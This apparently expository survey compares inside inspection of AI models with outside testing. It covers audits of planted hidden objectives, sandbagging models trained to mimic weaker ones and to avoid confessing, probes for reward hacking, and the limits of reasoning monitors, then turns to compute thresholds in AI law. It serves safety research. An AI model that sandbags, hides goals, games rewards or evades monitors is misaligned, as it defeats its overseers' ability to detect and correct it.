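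The Harry Potter task is the most like a safety rule of the five, because the model has to hold back something it knows. On this task, confidence did better on longer passages, and inspection did slightly better when the researchers reworded the request (0.772 against 0.739).

Some representations in early layers strongly affected the network's answers but predicted its errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these representations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

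### How much the output shows without inspection

On some questions, an assessor may be able to tell whether a model's answers are right from its output probabilities, without access to its activations. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares the two methods on four sets of questions. On three of them, asking the model Qwen2-7B whether its answer was true, and reading the probability it gave to "true," separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as its activations did (0.93 to 0.95, against 0.91 to 0.97). On the fourth, TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, this probability did no better than guessing (0.48), while the activations reached 0.93.

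Inspecting the model's internals was therefore much better only where the model was confidently wrong. Those are the cases where an assessor most needs help, but the internal measure had an advantage because researchers had fitted it to examples labeled as right or wrong.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that an apparently hidden ability can sometimes be recovered from a model's output with very little effort. In one experiment, a model asked to judge whether items were valid answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was no better than chance. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" was usually larger for valid items. Moving the threshold at which a gap counted as a "yes" raised accuracy to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%. Someone who had found the correct verdicts with a probe might have concluded that the model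 had an ability its behavior could not reveal, although the only problem was a badly placed threshold.

A probe can also keep working after the behavior it seems to explain has changed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tests whether models can tell evaluation prompts from real-use prompts. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original wording still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, with an AUC-ROC of at least 0.98. The model still represented the difference but no longer answered accordingly, so an inspector who predicted its answers from that representation would have been wrong.

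### Predicting from familiar inputs alone

Counterfactual simulation examines the model while it processes the unfamiliar input, which an assessor forecasting behavior before release usually doesn't have. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder problem of predicting a model's response to unfamiliar inputs from its internals on familiar ones.

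Researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training examples equally well. By the counting rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. By the nesting rule, each closing parenthesis must also come after the opening one it matches. The string `(())` passes both rules and `())))` fails both. The researchers left out of the training set every string that passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule, such as `))((`.

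Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings for which the two rules give different answers. Sixty-six models accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, roughly as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 judged each string only by its first symbol. This third rule gives the wrong answer for many familiar strings, so the models can't have relied on it there. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only where the training data penalized it.

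The forecasts relied on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that look up earlier tokens. In some models, a head consistently gave either more or less attention to the points where a string broke the nesting rule because more parentheses had closed than opened. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a head that showed this pattern on familiar strings rejected most of the unfamiliar ones. However, about a third of the models that rejected most of the unfamiliar strings had no such head.

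Li and colleagues also compared this sign with a forecast based on each model's number of layers, number of heads per layer, and weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. The table gives the AUC-ROC for identifying the models that followed the nesting rule.

| Basis of the forecast | New models with settings already seen | New models with settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Design and training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
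| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Design predicted behavior better than learned structure did when the researchers already knew how similar models had behaved. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, design was hardly better than guessing, while the internal signs still had some value. A developer's newest model is usually the second kind of case. But an AUC-ROC of 0.73 means that the forecast would rank the wrong model first in about a quarter of pairs, which is a weak basis for deciding whether to release a model.

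Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads were responsible for the behavior they predicted. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the string, which removes any pattern. For one type of head, this made the models follow the nesting rule less, as expected. For the other type, it made them follow the rule more, so the pattern had been reducing the behavior it predicted.

The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. An inspector who removed these heads and tested the model only on familiar strings would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered. Many causal experiments on language models have this weakness because researchers run them on the inputs they already have.

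In a second experiment, 79 language models learned to turn English statements into questions. A model could learn from the training examples to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance," the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Attention heads that attended to the main verb on familiar sentences predicted which models would follow the second rule, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. Removing this attention pattern barely changed the models' behavior.

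These results can be reconciled with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that features with a causal role were the most reliable predictors, because the two groups were predicting different things. Huang and colleagues predicted one model's behavior across inputs, and a feature the model doesn't use can easily stop correlating with its answers when the inputs change. Li and colleagues compared many models with similar training, where a by-product of learning a rule can indicate which models learned it. They claim only that features can predict behavior without causing it, not that this is generally the case. To know that such a by-product was a reliable sign, they needed many models whose behavior on the unfamiliar strings they had already seen. Nobody trains 270 versions of a frontier model, so a sign of this kind would be hard to validate for one.

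### Orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also predict almost perfectly while lacking the structure that people assume it needs. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which let him predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, and could then solve problems about things other than planets' positions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which of the two a transformer resembles. (Vafa had also led the study of the Manhattan networks.)

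They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that already represents Newton's law:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor. When the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described them, it found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. In one set, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

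Vafa and colleagues tested the network's behavior without looking at its activations. They gave it a little new training and observed how it extended what it had learned, because they doubted that an internal reading would show how a model behaves on new data. They did the same with networks trained on the board game Othello. When they trained one to draw the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seemed to have kept only as much of the board as they needed to choose a legal move. Networks that scored better on the researchers' measure of learned structure also did better when retrained for new tasks, such as working out which player had more pieces. Structure therefore did predict performance on new tasks here, but the researchers measured that structure through behavior under retraining.

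In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied by examining the network's internal structure. They traced part of the failure to a design choice by Vafa and colleagues, who had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network each bin as an unrelated symbol. The network therefore had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbors, and Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. Without an accurate map of positions, it could hardly calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

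They then trained transformers on simplified orbits with ordinary numerical coordinates and probed them for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse. When a network could see 100 past positions, the probes recovered the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only the last two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Because a probe finds only what the researcher has specified, the network that lacked Newton's law could have had a coherent structure that nobody had thought to look for, rather than a collection of unconnected tricks.

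This gives some support to judging by design, because how far back a network's input extended determined which structure it learned. But people would have needed to run the experiment to know that.

The network that fitted ellipses also made more accurate predictions, so an assessor choosing by test score would have preferred it. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network that calculates forces would predict better in situations far from its training, but they didn't test this. If a second star entered the system, for example, the planet would no longer follow an ellipse, but forces would still determine its path.

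### Forecasting a change of character

The tasks involving orbits and parentheses have correct answers. Two studies from 2025 are more relevant to safety because they examine how further training changes traits such as malice and flattery.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues worked with Anthropic to study evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) in two small open models. For each trait, they instructed a model to show it, then to avoid it, and took the average difference between the model's activations in the two cases. They call the resulting direction a persona vector. Anthropic later took the same kind of average difference for test awareness.

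The researchers then trained the models on various sets of examples. Some examples openly displayed a trait, and others only contained mistakes, for instance in mathematics. The more this training moved a model along the persona vector for a trait, the more strongly the model showed that trait afterward, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

The researchers could also forecast changes in the trait before any training. They measured how far the answers in the training set lay along the vector, and compared this with the model's own answers to the same questions. A large difference predicted a large change. Such a forecast could warn a developer about data that looks harmless. According to the researchers, the method caught some examples that a language model had missed when it read the data directly.

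*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, studies how a model trained to give bad advice in one narrow field, such as health or car maintenance, may begin to give malicious answers about unrelated matters. The researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, using a tool that breaks activations into many separate features. One feature that stood out, which they named the "toxic persona," was most active on text that quoted morally dubious characters.

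When the researchers strengthened this feature in the original model, the model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the retrained models, the malice decreased. The feature's activity also helped predict which retrained models would misbehave. So it passed both kinds of test, predicting the behavior and affecting it. The finding also explains why training on bad advice affects answers on unrelated subjects, if the model is partly learning to write like a certain kind of character.

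In these studies, researchers predicted general shifts in a model's behavior, which ordinary questions can reveal once they have happened. The studies don't show that the same methods would find a goal the model acts on only in rare circumstances. Researchers also obtained the persona vectors by telling a model to play a part, and a model that acquired a goal in training might represent it differently from one acting out an instruction.

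### From correct answers to dangerous goals

None of these studies predicts whether a model will pursue a dangerous goal in a situation nobody has tried. Researchers have trained probes for tendencies that sound more relevant, including dishonesty and power-seeking, but *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) points out that these probes measure properties of the current run, not what the model would do in later ones. The paper's own forecaster does predict later behavior, but only on inputs related to one already observed. From a single run, it estimates how consistent the model's answers would be if it ran again and how they would change if the input changed.

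Counterfactual simulation is useful when an inspector has the input but doesn't know whether the model's answer is right. With a dangerous goal, the inspector can usually recognize bad behavior, such as an agent refusing to give up its passwords, but doesn't know what situation would lead to it. An inspector who knew the situation could run the agent in it and see what it does.

The method also needs an account of how the model does the task correctly, and Huang and colleagues took theirs from years of research on simple puzzles. Nobody has a comparable account of what determines whether a large model obeys an order that conflicts with its current project. Inspection lost most of its advantage on the exam questions, where the researchers understood only a small part of the process, which suggests the same would happen here.

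The parentheses experiment is a closer match for the two office agents, only one of which had a hidden goal. The agents' policies, like the counting and nesting rules, agree on every familiar case and differ on an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues showed that signs visible on familiar cases can sometimes reveal which of two such rules a network has learned. This refutes the claim that two systems with the same record can't be told apart until they act differently.

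The forecast relied on conditions that an assessor of the office agents wouldn't have. The researchers knew both rules in advance, could generate as many strings as they liked to tell them apart, and had plenty of models that followed each rule. An inspector using the five general statistics of attention doesn't need a theory of which pattern to look for, but does need to learn from models with known behavior. For hidden goals, those models would have to be ones that researchers had deliberately trained to have such goals, and a sign that reveals planted goals may not reveal goals that arose by accident.

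A detector's flags would also be less reliable if dangerous models were rare. Li and colleagues' sign was right 96% of the time partly because nesting models were common in their population. Suppose a detector catches 68% of dangerous models, about the share of nesting models that their sign identified, and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, it will flag about 7 of them along with about 30 harmless ones, and miss the other 3. A flag would then be a good reason to investigate a model further, but the absence of one would be poor evidence that the model was safe.

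A model's goals might also be harder to locate than the position of a name. In the name puzzle, one small part of the activations carries that position, and copying that part changes the answer. An agent's tendency to resist an order could instead depend on its estimate of whether anyone is watching, what it expects to lose, and how it interprets its instructions. An inspector could find an accurate representation of each and still not know how they combine. In a simple example of this, rewording the evaluation prompts changed the model's answers but left its internal distinction intact.

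People who prefer to judge by behavior can try to predict it without examining a model's internal structure. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses the probabilities that models state when questioned to predict their decisions in separate prompts. For less capable models, the connection was weak and noisy. More capable models more consistently acted when their apparent belief passed a fixed threshold, and predictions about them held up better in new settings. If this trend continues, the behavior of stronger models may become easier to predict from the outside, at least when they have no reason to conceal anything.

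The same coherence would make a hidden goal more serious, because a system that acts consistently on its beliefs will also pursue a bad goal more consistently. But in these experiments, the researchers knew what decision they were asking for and could ask about the relevant belief directly. An assessor of the office agent with the hidden goal wouldn't know which question to ask and couldn't be sure the answer was truthful. Internal evidence could help if it revealed a belief or target that the agent's answers left out, but testing this would require a model whose hidden goal somebody already knew.

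## Audits that compare outside testing with inside inspection

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden goal in a model so that they know what it is. They then give the model to people or AI agents who don't know the goal, and compare how often different tools help them identify it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, reports an early audit of this kind at Anthropic. The audited model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, even where the scores were mistaken. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, describes how such a model learns this objective. It is first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which lists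 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then teaches it to act on 47 of the 52 and to conceal that it is doing so. Marks and colleagues found that their model also acted on listed preferences that this training hadn't rewarded, so it had learned more than a set of separate habits. An auditor who notices chocolate in odd recipes therefore still has to find the objective that explains it.

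Three of the four teams succeeded. They had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used inside inspection, trick prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team, which failed, could only exchange messages with the model.

The successful teams had two advantages over the fourth, so the result is weaker evidence for inside inspection than it is often taken to be. Stephen Casper and colleagues had already distinguished the two in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). White-box access lets an auditor read a model's activations, attack it more effectively and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit needs both, but an auditor who gets only one would want to know which is more useful.

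A follow-up by Trenton Bricken and colleagues suggests that much of the tool's value came from the data it was trained on. They replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave the agents a sparse autoencoder, the kind of feature-finding tool that had exposed GPT-4o's "toxic persona." According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed when the autoencoder had been trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed when its training data lacked those documents. The tool may have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

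### Models that hide an ability

Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers from AISI and the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, tested whether it could be detected. A red team trained five models from the same 70-billion-weight base, and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging. The red team locked some abilities of two models behind a password, as in the earlier elicitation experiments, and did not train the other three to sandbag. It could also add harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

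In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes for deception. It identified one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging. In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the team could also retrain the models on a few worked examples from a stronger model. It then found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by calling all five sandbaggers.

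The outside methods failed because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to copy the outputs of a real, weaker model, so the transcripts looked like ordinary incompetence. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team couldn't tell how far to trust the readings.

Retraining worked best. One correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagger. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score after retraining didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That matters less to an assessor who only wants to know the most a model can do, because retraining removes the sandbagging whether or not anyone has detected it. The demonstration had to come from a test on which the model was sandbagging, since training on other tests didn't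 restore the hidden ability.

The largest gain in this game therefore came from being allowed to change the weights. Reading activations helped less and was less reliable. Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier practice game, so they do not give detection rates. After the game they got promising results with other methods of inside inspection, but by then they knew which models they should have flagged.

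### Fifty-six models with planted habits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with enough models to report results as percentages. The researchers planted 14 habits in copies of one open model. One copy slightly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, one gives Anthropic researchers only praise, and one fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. Some copies learned their habit from documents describing it, and others from sample conversations showing it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess. The milder version of this training showed the copies good evasive replies, and the stronger version also penalized confessions. Combining the 14 habits with the two ways of teaching them and the two strengths of training against confession gives 56 models.

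The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each target, then submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each target with each of 13 sets of tools, for more than 11,000 audits in total.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best additions did not read the target's activations. One makes the target continue raw text outside the chat format, another makes it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the third supplies the opening words of its reply. None of these helped when the agent used them unaided, but when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for each, success rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%.

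For example, chat alone rarely exposed the model that flattered Anthropic researchers, and none of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped. When the helper had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated staff of different companies, and it found the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned it.

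The agent's results with the five inside tools depended on the target's training:

| Source of the habit | Training against confession | Effect of inside tools, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Changed by less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Fell by 3.8 points |

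The gains and losses roughly cancel out. Much of the loss comes from one tool, which altered the target's activations to make it more honest. This often led the target to admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads. The other four tools together do about three points better than chat alone.

An inside tool could still help a lot in a particular case. The agent spotted a planted bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to governance and criticism of government. It spotted the bias in 14 audits with a tool that describes activations in words, but in 15 with each of two outside tools.

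These results count against the idea that inside inspection is generally the stronger method, but the outside tools need more than a chat window. A developer has to let the auditor drop the chat format or write part of the reply. The tools also succeed partly by recovering training data. Raw text completion found the habit in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the milder training, probably because a model trained on documents about its own habit tends to generate similar ones. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

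The ranking also depends on the auditing agent's skill. When a sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contests, which pointed to the faked solutions, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. It never used unaided text completion in two thirds of the audits where that tool was available. A more capable auditor might get more out of either kind of tool.

### Turning activations into text and back

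One obstacle for the agent was that lists of features are long, noisy and hard to interpret. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that produces sentences. They call it a natural language autoencoder, and it works as follows:

1. The researchers record an activation h, a long list of numbers, from one layer of the target model as it reads some text.
2. A copy of the target, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of it, less than 500 tokens long.
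3. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Call its attempt ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when ĥ is close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* gives the reason for the reconstructor. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong, but anyone can measure how much of the original it allows a reader to recover. The measure is

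1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always answered h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If answering h̄ leaves an average squared error of 0.50 and using the descriptions cuts it to 0.15, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions lose a good part of the information.

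A description can score well without being true, or even readable. The readable style comes from a preliminary stage in which both copies learn from summaries written by another Claude model. In some early runs without this stage, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To test whether the two copies had developed a private code within normal-looking sentences, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

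The researchers also edited descriptions of the model's activations to see whether its behavior changed. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. It then gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd or even numbers, so the description had probably captured something the model was using. However, the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

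A fault in an early version of Opus 4.6 provided a more practical check. The model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the model used it, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers then suspected the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

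Many descriptions also make false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training didn't reduce the rate. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs over several neighboring words is more likely to be true. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but this doesn't work for the claims the auditor wants, which are about what the model believed or intended.

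### The hidden objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then planted the earlier objective of pleasing reward models in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and had agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit it. An agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. The researchers excluded the Oxford documents from the autoencoders' training data to prevent the shortcut that may have explained the earlier successes.

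Agents with only conversation and the natural language autoencoder could find the cause. Typically an agent triggered a habit, such as adding chocolate to an unsuitable recipe, and read a description from the autoencoder that identified the habit as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders showed features for individual habits but not the idea connecting them, and didn't reliably help.

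The new tool raised the success rate of agents that could also search the complete training data, but it didn't help agents that could search only the first-stage data. Agents with only the first-stage data searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents with the complete data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be. An auditor who has the right part of the training data may therefore not need to look inside the model.

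The success without training data is the best evidence in these audits for inside inspection, but it doesn't depend only on reading activations. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contain what the model learned about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training the verbalizer drew out this latent knowledge. They also acknowledge that a verbalizer could describe more than the activation contains. Part of the gain may therefore come from retraining a copy of the audited model to reveal what it learned, which resembles the way one demonstration restored the sandbagging models' abilities.

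Two choices also made the task easier than an audit of an unfamiliar model. First, the researchers read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for the biases of reward models. Versions of the tool trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but never reward models. Second, the researchers revised the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought an earlier scheme had undervalued. That revision may be fair, but it was not independent, because Anthropic built the model, the tool and the test.

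The computation required also limits the method. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to use the method on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The records from the Hugging Face break-in were far longer.

### Probes for reward hacking

A probe needs only a small calculation on numbers the network has already produced, so it can run on everything a model does. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports on probes for a form of misconduct that nobody planted. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

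Its researchers ran three leading open models on three common tests for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and test. They define reward hacking broadly, and their examples include copying a remembered solution and reasoning about hidden tests, which are much less serious than breaking into a company.

They then looked for an internal sign by calculating an average difference in activations from simple invented coding examples, much as other researchers had done for persona vectors. To find out what the resulting direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test, and another described a program that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps. Goodfire says probes built on this signal detect cases that language models miss when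 monitoring written reasoning, and work well beyond the data used to train them.

Both passages discuss cheating without being acts of cheating. A probe might respond to the topic of cheating, so an honest agent fixing a flawed test could set it off. The double negatives in the sandbagging game show how easily something irrelevant can trigger a probe. Comparing the probes with monitors also requires a reliable way to decide which runs were reward hacking, and that decision affects the result because the definition is so broad.

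The gain here comes from inspecting the model's internals, since the probes need neither the model's original training data nor a retrained copy of the model. Much of the gain is in how many transcripts can be checked. Goodfire points out that Anthropic's investigation of its own hacking incidents involved 481 million transcripts, far too many for people to read, and that having a second language model judge everything is slow and expensive.

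### Planted goals and natural ones

In the audits with planted goals, the way the goals were planted may have made them easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A goal that arose gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely, in which case tools that inspect the model's internals would do worse than they did in these audits.

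Planting can also make outside testing look less effective than it is. The red team trained its sandbagging models directly to underperform, so they never had to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might have caught them. Taylor and colleagues think a model that worked out its own strategy could therefore be easier to detect, or harder if it adapted to attempts to expose it. The audits therefore don't show which method would do better on a goal that wasn't planted.

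A plausible description of internals can also point to the wrong conclusion. In one test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception, which an auditor could easily have read as a plan to mislead the user. But these references appeared only at the answer. Another method showed that the model had worked out 491 before it called the calculator and relied more on that result than on the calculator's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not planned a deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this kind of research.

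### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote, in what it called a pragmatic vision for the field, that most existing techniques struggle with behavior that involves "large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The Hugging Face break-in fits that description well. Henry searched METR's and OpenAI's reports on the break-in for words such as "activation" and "interpretability" and found none, so as far as those reports show, nobody examined the agents' internals.

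The pragmatic turn followed a disappointment described in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Researchers had hoped to decompose networks into clear features, but different teams' maps of the same model disagreed, and the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods for uses such as lie detection. Some researchers remain optimistic. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neuron directions he audited in one open model have a single main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the work important but warns against comparing this figure directly with a much lower earlier one, and doubts that the result means the problem will soon be solved.

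Anthropic has also moved away from trying to understand networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey says the company's team now favors work likely to affect safety within 6 to 18 months. His reason largely concerns outside methods. Monitors that read outputs could miss more because more of a model's thinking may happen outside its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

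These statements are compatible, because Google DeepMind's team was describing how little the tools could do in late 2025, while Lindsey was explaining why people will need better ones. The growing need is not evidence that the tools will meet it, and outside monitoring hasn't failed yet. Henry notes that OpenAI claims its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

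Outside auditors have begun to get some of the access that Casper and colleagues asked for. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluators can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Goodfire will analyze model internals. Apollo will combine training records, tests and evidence from internal use to assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions even if they are unfavorable, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, so readers may not be able to check all the evidence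 behind them.

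## What laws and developers' safety policies rely on

OpenAI gave these evaluators access by agreement, not because a law required it. The laws passed so far mostly decide which models need attention by how much computing went into training them. Developers then test what those models can do and choose which safeguards to add under their own policies.

### Training compute as a first filter

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured by benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as an addition).

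California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set the figure ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in most other ways. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to state officials. The strictest duties in Illinois apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent annual audits, which begin in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

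Compute is useful to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb for a standard network is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. A network with a trillion weights and 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both thresholds. One with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10²⁴, which is below both. The AI Act takes advantage of this. Under its Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a developer should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training hasn't finished.

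But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for some dangerous ability every year. If the ability takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today, a model could have it next year without crossing the American threshold, and in four years without crossing the European one. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary to reflect such gains. A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly likewise included a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

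A developer can also compress a large model into a smaller one with relatively little extra computing. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission also counts the original model's compute when it decides whether the smaller one falls under the Act's general-purpose rules.

These totals leave out the computing a model does in use. They also don't change when a better setup raises the model's scores, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, or when a developer adds tools or safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products that have identical weights, and therefore the same training compute, but pose different risks. Fable 5 is for general use, and when its safeguards detect a request about a dangerous subject such as hacking, an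 older model can answer instead. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners.

The European Commission can consider more factors when it designates a model itself. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* begin with the number of weights, the training data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. Later criteria include benchmark results, the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can access and its number of users.

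In December 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that one suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

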